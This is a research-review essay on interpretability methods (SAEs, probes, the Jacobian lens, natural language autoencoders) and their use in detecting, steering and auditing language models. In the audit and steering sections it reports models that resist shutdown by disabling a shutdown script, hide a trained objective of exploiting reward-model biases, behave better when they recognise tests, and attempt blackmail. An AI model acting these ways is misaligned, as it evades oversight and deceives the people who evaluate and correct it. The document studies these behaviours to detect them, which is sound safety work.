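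A successful intervention supports a feature only relative to the alternatives the researcher compared it with and the restrictions she placed on the alignment. A score of 90 per cent is good evidence if the same method reaches 50 per cent on an untrained network, but almost no evidence if it reaches 90 per cent there too. These comparisons are just as important for observable features as for latents. DAS begins with a human label, but a flexible enough alignment could find that label in a network that had learned nothing.

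Observable features do have one advantage in these tests. An interchange intervention requires a causal model that predicts the new answer, and a latent without a description provides no specific prediction. Researchers can ablate such a latent and see that something changes, but they can't say whether it was the right change until someone states what the latent represents. The description can use new terms, such as a position on a circle that wraps around 30 times, as long as people can calculate the feature's value for any input. A postulated feature therefore has to become partly observable before researchers can apply the most demanding causal test to it.

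## How much of a network's computation can be stated in human terms?

People can calculate a feature's value only if someone can say what the feature is, but a network may rely on properties that nobody has noticed. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier labels it a cat. They call such a picture an adversarial example, and many used to regard the mislabeling as a malfunction.

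### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that classifiers respond to real patterns in adversarial images. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust when that average stays positive even after an adversary slightly changes each image to lower y × f(x). Suppose a feature is 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats, and an imperceptible change can shift it by 0.5. The feature is useful but not robust, because the adversary can lower y × f(x) from 0.2 to −0.3.

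They then tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features.

1. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, and picked a new class at random for each.
2. They changed each photograph slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to the new class.
3. They used the new class as the label, so most labels looked wrong to people, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog.
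4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent for normal training. A stricter version gave every class a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs, so the visible shape of a dog pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned something from the tiny changes that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

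The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether non-robust features belong to the objects or are artefacts of how networks process images. Lens flare is an artefact in this sense because it comes from the camera, not the scene, but it still shows roughly where the sun was. Non-robust features might likewise predict "cat" reliably without being properties of cats.

Later work partly supports both sides. In 2019, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that teach a new classifier nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reported that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as without labels, which suggests that these features depend on the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed that adversarial examples arise from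 interference between overlapping directions. On the other hand, Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that when people had to say which of two subtly altered pictures looked more like a cat, their choices agreed with the alteration slightly more often than chance.

So it remains unclear whether we can learn anything about cats from non-robust features. But the classifiers rely on these features either way, which makes them a real case of the problem that was hypothetical in the AlphaFold example.

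### Unfamiliar ideas that experts can learn

Good teaching may be enough for people to understand some unfamiliar properties. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its network that chess players did not already know.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the activations z⁺ along AlphaZero's chosen continuation with the activations z⁻ along a worse one. They looked for a direction v with v · z⁺ at least as large as v · z⁻ at every step, and preferred directions with few non-zero entries. Such a direction might represent a plan that the better continuation follows and the worse one doesn't.

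Most of the directions were useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction, and kept the direction only if this version then played more like AlphaZero in other positions that illustrated the same direction. They also checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the direction better than patterns from human games did.

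Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each tried only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one puzzle, and there was no control group to show how much practice alone would have helped. The result is still encouraging because the grandmasters were given examples rather than definitions. People may be able to learn a concept from a network before anyone has a word for it, although the filter favoured concepts that are easy to teach.

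In a case from particle physics, human-defined quantities turned out to be enough. Collisions in an accelerator produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. A network given images of jets distinguished those from W bosons, a kind of heavy particle, from ordinary ones better than a classifier that used six standard quantities, such as the jet's mass. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020), Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson wanted to know what information the network used that the six quantities didn't capture.

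Faucett and colleagues measured agreement by taking one jet of each kind and checking whether two classifiers ranked them in the same order. If the network gives the jets 0.9 and 0.4 and a physical quantity gives them 12 and 7, the two agree on that pair, although their scales differ. The researchers collected the pairs on which the six quantities disagreed with the network. They then searched a large library of formulas for the one whose rankings of those pairs best matched the network's. Each formula was built from the particles' energies and the angles between them. Adding one formula of a type that physicists had overlooked closed the performance gap.

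This result supports the default version of the preference. A wider search among observable features succeeded after the first set failed, much as "mine" and "yours" did for Othello. But the physicists had a library in which every entry already had a definition, and nobody has a comparable library for language. The method also compares only decisions, so it can match a network's answers without matching its steps, as with the formula for modular addition.

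### New words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for the concepts in a network, on the premise that people and networks have different concepts. Using an existing word therefore invites the same confirmation bias as labeling a probe. A new word avoids this, but it should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be precise, so naming a single activation would be pointless.

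They tried this with a language model by adding a word to its vocabulary. Every word in the vocabulary has a vector, which the model receives when the word appears in a prompt. They trained the new word's vector on examples of the responses it should produce and left the model's weights unchanged. One new word gave users better control over the length of responses. Another made the model's answers to a repeated prompt more varied.

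These experiments show that people can teach a model words for length and variety, which are both human concepts. They don't show that people can learn a new word from a model. A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), explored this by asking models to define their new words, then testing each definition in a prompt in place of the word. Some definitions that worked included terms that seemed unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model, so a definition can pass the test and still mislead a person who reads it.

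### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) labels directions in a language model with words from the model's own vocabulary. For a given word, its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later.

1. For one position in a text, they compute how a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ would change the final layer's activation at that position and each later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
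2. They average the Jacobians over positions and over a thousand texts:

   J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. They then multiply J by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. Each row of WJ is a direction at layer ℓ labeled with a token. To read a new activation, they rank the tokens by their scores.

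The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Suppose a small step along one direction raises the score for "spider" at rates of 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, for an average of 2. If the rates for another direction are 6, −3 and −3, the average is zero, so the lens omits that direction despite its strong effect in the first text.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the model's middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

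The J-space is the part of activation space that the lens can describe. A point belongs to the J-space if it is a weighted sum of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, after subtracting the share that random directions could explain.

But that small part had a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for various concepts without using the lens, then split each into a J-space component and a remainder. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of and name something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. In a second, they swapped the unstated middle step needed to answer a question.

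| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer changed to fit the new middle step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance of the concept directions in the first experiment, and usually 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second is better evidence, because the model never has to output the middle step.

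Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of layers, while sparing the words the model was about to produce. The strongest suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, and made its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It also did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because it then had less to keep in its activations.

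Some computation outside the J-space can also be stated in human terms, so the total is not limited to 10 per cent. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to track the number of characters in the current line, which anyone can count. No numbers appeared in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used an observable property both times, but the property appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked about it. Most SAE latents also lie outside the J-space, and many of them concern syntax and similar details that linguists can describe.

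The figure therefore measures what the model is ready to output, and only in terms of single tokens. It doesn't measure computation, because a direction with little variance can be essential to an answer.

### Outside opinions on the lens

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when it becomes available to many brain processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) respond to this comparison and to the method in three separate pieces that Anthropic invited.

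Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see many parallels with the brain. They also warn that 25 active tokens need not mean 25 ideas, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that some representations are unusually accessible to the rest of the model, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single system. They add that the J-space may include things that don't belong to such a system and may omit part of it. For example, it could miss a model's representation of sheepdogs if no single token stands for them.

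Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He reproduced the multilingual results but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thinks the failures may be due to a weaker model or to mistakes in the replication. Swapping the middle step of a two-step question had an effect, but swapping the final answer worked better, so that test could not show that the model used the middle step. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but less so for confirming them.

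Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one for "what does it mean". Nanda and two collaborators also found that several of these tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, for instance after the first line of what might be a poem. With an English vocabulary, they might have missed this. Steering against the tokens made the model less likely to notice puns, though removing them had little effect, and Nanda describes the results as preliminary. If they hold up, what the lens can reveal depends partly on which phrases a model's designers happened to make into tokens.

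### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the latents of an SAE with ordinary text, which avoids the restriction to single tokens.

1. A copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
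2. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The paper reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average error to the average error from always guessing the mean activation. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Its autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

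This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and when training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what it imagined a language model would attend to in a text, and trained both copies on these summaries first. This initial training already explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. They acknowledge that it also introduced unknown biases, and the later descriptions kept the style of the summaries.

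The two copies could have developed a private code, such as one in which the order of the sentences carried information that no reader would notice. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Text can explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance while the J-space covers at most 10 per cent because the two figures measure different things. The lens has to add up a few fixed directions, whereas the reconstructor is a large network that can use everything it has learned to turn a paragraph into an activation. If the paragraph mentions a Korean dynasty, the reconstructor can fill in much of what usually goes with such a text. The higher figure measures how much a copy of the model can recover from the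 description, which may be more than a person would understand from it.

### Audits with readable text

The descriptions have already led researchers to hypotheses they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

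Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent had to investigate the model and discover that it knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

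Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data, but an SAE did not reliably help. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, the autoencoder gave no advantage. It also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

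This success doesn't fully establish that the activations contained the idea of a reward model's biases. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the invented study too. Given an activation that represented chocolate in a recipe, it might have added the idea of the biases from what it had learned. The hint would be useful to an auditor either way, but it would support a claim about what the model was computing at that moment only if the activation contained the idea.

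### What a readable description proves

Some of the descriptions' claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a particular source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

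In the toy layer, a false description can give a perfect reconstruction. Suppose a French recipe for leek soup has the activation (1, 1.73), and the verbalizer describes it as "a French recipe for onion soup". The layer has no direction for vegetables, so the reconstructor still returns (1, 1.73). A false claim can even improve the reconstruction, since "onion soup" indicates that the text is about cooking.

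Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a single description were true. Repetition was a better guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be right.

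Claims about what a model is doing are harder to check than claims about a text. One example is the claim that a model represents a conversation as a test, which matters because the model may then behave better than it would in normal use. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated this in its output. The rate for ordinary coding conversations was 4 per cent. The rate of such descriptions rose when researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

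These results support the comparison between conditions, but not the exact rates. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test, so choosing 100 tokens could have given a higher rate. On one evaluation, which tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions suggested awareness less often than the model's own words did.

An intervention can test a single claim more directly. In one experiment, a system prompt implied that Opus 4.6 would get a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at one token, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's own increased how often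 it gave odd numbers, and by more than adding a random direction did. Since the edit did not tell the model to choose an odd number, this is fairly good evidence that the description had captured something about the reward. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the effect did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Words from the Jacobian lens raise a similar difficulty. In the blackmail evaluation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related tokens from Sonnet 4.5. The model then said that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none. The model may no longer have represented the situation as a test. But Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped it from writing such words, which would have affected what it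 wrote next. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which the model has to act on the idea that the situation is a test without writing anything first.

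## Which kind of feature works better for detection, steering and discovery?

Developers often want to use a feature before anyone has settled what it represents. They may want to detect harmful prompts, steer a model to write about a chosen subject, or discover whether it has learned something nobody expected. Researchers have compared observable and postulated features on all three tasks. So far, which kind works better depends mostly on whether people can already name what they are looking for.

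### Detecting a known concept

To detect French, a developer can train an ordinary probe on the activations, or run the activations through an SAE and train the probe on a few latents. A good argument for using the SAE is that if it already has a latent for French, the probe only has to find that latent. It should then need fewer examples and be less likely to learn an accidental pattern, such as all the French texts being recipes.

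In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about texts, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence was grammatical. They recorded a language model's activation at the last token of each text and ran it through a public SAE. For each question, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a logistic regression on those latents alone. The competing methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the activations directly.

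If researchers try enough SAEs, one will beat an ordinary probe on some test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two hypothetical practitioners, one who had only ordinary methods and one who also had SAE probes. For each dataset, both chose the method that did best on validation data before applying it to the test data. With plenty of training data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall than the first.

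An SAE has little to offer when examples are plentiful, so the researchers made the task harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not improve results on average under any of these conditions. The researchers also changed the test texts for eight datasets, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Here too, logistic regression on the activations did better than the SAE probe.

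The task in one of these datasets was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". An SAE latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The description was good for English but too broad, which testing only in English would not have revealed.

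Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result on a more practical problem, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team had expected SAEs to do better, because they thought a more interpretable classifier should be more robust. It also cites an exception from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that SAEs made better classifiers of personal information, though not on English-only data.

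Some earlier evidence in favour of SAEs came from a weak comparison. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their own datasets, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Adding an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily reduced the share to 8.7 per cent.

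SAE probes might still be worth using if they helped people find faults in their data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was also active on many sentences that are labelled grammatical in CoLA, a standard dataset. Most of those sentences were ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority vote differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space.

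Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have discovered both faults with logistic regression. The grammar latent still had the advantage of being considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences. A likely reason is that the logistic regression had learned from the wrong labels and the SAE had not.

These results, like the poor performance of SAE latents at locating known causal variables, give little reason to use current SAEs for a concept that people can label. They are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real. A linear probe with enough examples can find a useful direction on its own, so even a perfect list of the network's features might improve the probe only slightly. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says a future kind of SAE might be useful, but warns that this hope is not a reason to think well of current ones.

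### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE latents, 500 for each of two layers in each of two Gemma models. Most methods that needed examples received 72 responses that contained the concept, written by another language model, and 72 ordinary ones.

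The simplest method based on activations is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. In the toy layer, a French recipe has the activation (1, 1.73) and an English recipe (−1, 1.73). The difference is (2, 0), which is the French direction at strength 2. Badly chosen examples would give a mixed direction, as they do for a probe. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to do well at both detection and steering. For the SAE, they strengthened the latent whose label named the concept.

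A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, responding to the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was their harmonic mean. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of them gets zero. Strong steering can easily produce an answer that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the question, and this scoring gives such an answer zero.

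For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only activation-based method competitive with these two, followed by the difference in means and then SAEs. In a separate detection test, the difference in means was among the best methods, while SAEs were again not competitive. The choice of concepts could put SAEs at a disadvantage, even though every concept came from an SAE latent's label. If a label was wrong, only the SAE's results were affected, because the other methods learned the concept from new examples.

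Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that labels were much of the problem. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, had put on their own posts. A latent for baseball should be active on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others. A latent for sport in general would be active on too many other posts, and a latent for one baseball team would be inactive on too many posts about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen scored each latent-tag pair on both counts, dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They chose a steering strength for each pair separately.

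With these changes, SAEs came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. The comparison favours SAEs, because a concept entered the test only if some latent already matched it well, whereas AxBench tested its methods on every concept on its list. Still, the result suggests that earlier SAE results were poor partly because people were steering with the wrong latents. Fixing this meant giving postulated features observable labels, and anyone with enough labelled posts to do that could also compute a difference in means.

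Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is also less suitable for changing what a model infers about its situation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

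The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team found this striking because, when it was working on SAEs, it would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept. However, the direction might have included something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but some other directions that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests did not lead it to attempt blackmail, so the choice of direction mattered.

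### Discovering what nobody labelled

The best case for SAEs is in discovery, because they produce a list of candidate concepts, while a probe can only be trained for a concept someone has already thought of. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset when there is already something definite to study. Peng and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that SAEs suit discovering unknown concepts but not working with known ones.

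While studying hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts, Obeso and Ferrando came across SAE latents that seemed to be active on the name of a person or thing only if the model could give correct facts about it, and others that did the reverse. Steering with these latents could make the model make up an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Many directions might disrupt a model's answers in this way, but this result is more convincing because the search that found the latents did not use the model's refusals to answer. It is easy to collect familiar and unfamiliar names and train an ordinary probe once someone has the idea, but here the idea came from looking through SAE latents.

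Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested discovery by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting the biases of reward models. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. It is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed, because the teams with the training data could find documents in it that plainly described the biases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The training data of a real model with a hidden objective might contain no such documents. In the later audits with natural language autoencoders, agents without access to the training data got no reliable help from an SAE.

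In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activations of the SAE's latents before and after this training and found several latents that seemed to represent personas. One for a toxic persona had a particularly strong effect on the bad behaviour. "Toxic character" is an ordinary label, and in hindsight one could build a probe for it from fiction, but it was less obvious beforehand that this probe would be useful for a model trained on insecure code.

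### A test case from particle physics

There are few independent ways to check a discovery in language, but physicists can measure many properties of the events they study. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) uses this advantage to study PolarBERT, a network that analyses simulated data from IceCube. IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records the light produced when neutrinos interact. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from.

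The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries and tested the latents against physical properties. To pass, a latent had to predict a property in new events and still do so when they compared only matched events, which were similar in other respects. Few latents passed. The best was active on bright events with little noise. It distinguished them from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching. A similar latent appeared in all four SAEs they trained from different seeds and passed every check in three of them.

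Simpler methods did well in comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, also needs no labels. Its tenth component identified clean events with an AUROC of 0.85, somewhat below that of the SAE's latent. PCA matched another latent on noisy events and was much better at identifying bright ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.53 for the latent most associated with brightness.

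Linear probes also decoded properties that no single latent captured. A linear probe separated the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest with an AUROC of 0.925, but no latent passed the checks for this property. Linear probes decoded the shape of the light pattern moderately well, while an SAE probe needed tens or hundreds of latents for most measures of shape.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then removed the latent for bright, clean events, and the average error in direction changed by only 0.03 degrees. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by 56 degrees, so the direction head used the summary but hardly used that latent. They also trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the error in direction. Removing the latent raised the predicted error by roughly a third, so one part of a network can use a feature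 that another part hardly uses.

The new head was useful for selecting events. The fifth with the lowest predicted error had a median error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees for the fifth with the most recorded light. But the researchers trained it using the known errors as labels, and a linear model did equally well. They also acknowledge that physicists would have expected bright, clean events to be easier. The SAE gave them the idea for the head and helped explain it, but someone could have built the same head without an SAE.

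Neither approach explained the direction head. The researchers calculated how the head's output responded to small changes in the summary, and found one direction to which it was especially sensitive across the dataset. This direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.15 with any of the validated latents, and it matched none of the physical properties the researchers had named. It described the head's sensitivity only across the dataset as a whole, and accounted for none of the sensitivity in a typical event. The strict version would exclude this direction because it had no name, and the SAE had not provided one.

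### Which features can people recognise?

A feature that nobody can recognise is of little use in an explanation for people, however well it works in a classifier. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people to compare individual neurons with directions from a learned dictionary in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The dictionaries came from a form of matrix factorisation that allows no negative numbers. Like an SAE, it rebuilds activations from a small set of directions.

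In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Someone who recognises what the images in the first group share, perhaps a texture or a kind of vehicle, should choose correctly, while guessing would be right half the time.

Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without recognising the pattern. For example, if the contrasting images showed monkeys and one of the two new images also showed a monkey, participants could easily reject it. In two later experiments, they therefore chose contrasting images that showed the same kinds of object as the activating images.

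| Experiment | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50, original contrasts | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched contrasts | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched contrasts | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary directions than with neurons every time. In the experiments with matched contrasts, their accuracy with the directions was higher in deeper layers. The directions also affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so they were not clearer merely because the researchers had chosen unimportant patterns. Matching the contrasts widened the gap for ResNet50, which suggests that the easy trials had hidden part of the difference. Colin and colleagues think their control only partly removed this problem.

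This is good evidence against using neurons as the default unit of explanation just because anyone can measure them. It is weaker evidence about human labels, because nobody chose either kind of unit to match a concept in advance. The dictionaries were also unusually small, with ten directions each. The researchers built one for each neuron from the 300 images that activated it most, and used one of its directions. A language model's SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, many of them much harder to tell apart. Picking the right image shows only that people see some common pattern, which may not be the one the network responds to.

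### Trying the simple method first

So the simple methods have mostly worked better on known concepts. This supports method minimalism, the DeepMind team's counterpart to the default version of the preference. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends choosing a task with a measurable result before trying any method, and it classes reading a model's written reasoning as a simple method.

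In the team's own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer when a message warned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning instead of starting what could have been a long search for a latent behind this apparent self-preservation. The model seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

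This explanation relies only on what a reader of the prompt could see, and its prediction could have failed. It may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

One objection to method minimalism is that doing better on a task is not the same as understanding a model. Prompting ranked first in AxBench, but a prompt that gets a model to write about bridges does not show how the model represents them. The latent that recognised ChatGPT's writing by its punctuation scored respectably, and anyone who looked only at its score would have drawn a false conclusion. The DeepMind team accepts that scores can mislead in this way, as they would for a lie detector that catches only models that write about lying.

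The team's answer is to choose tasks that require understanding, such as finding a hidden objective or predicting the effect of an intervention. For instance, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction, removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. The team also wants the final test to measure behaviour. If steering with a direction made from prompts about evaluations increases blackmail, the team considers that stronger evidence than a latent with a plausible label and some causal effect. This position is close to the tested version of the preference, but stricter about what counts as a test.

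The answer works less well for discovery because most tests, like the benchmark for causal variables, cover only concepts that people have already named. Audits partly avoid this by hiding the concept from the investigators, but somebody still had to think of it and train it into the model. Without a test for concepts nobody has thought of, it is also easy to excuse a method that finds nothing. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of SAEs without learning much about whether SAEs were useful.

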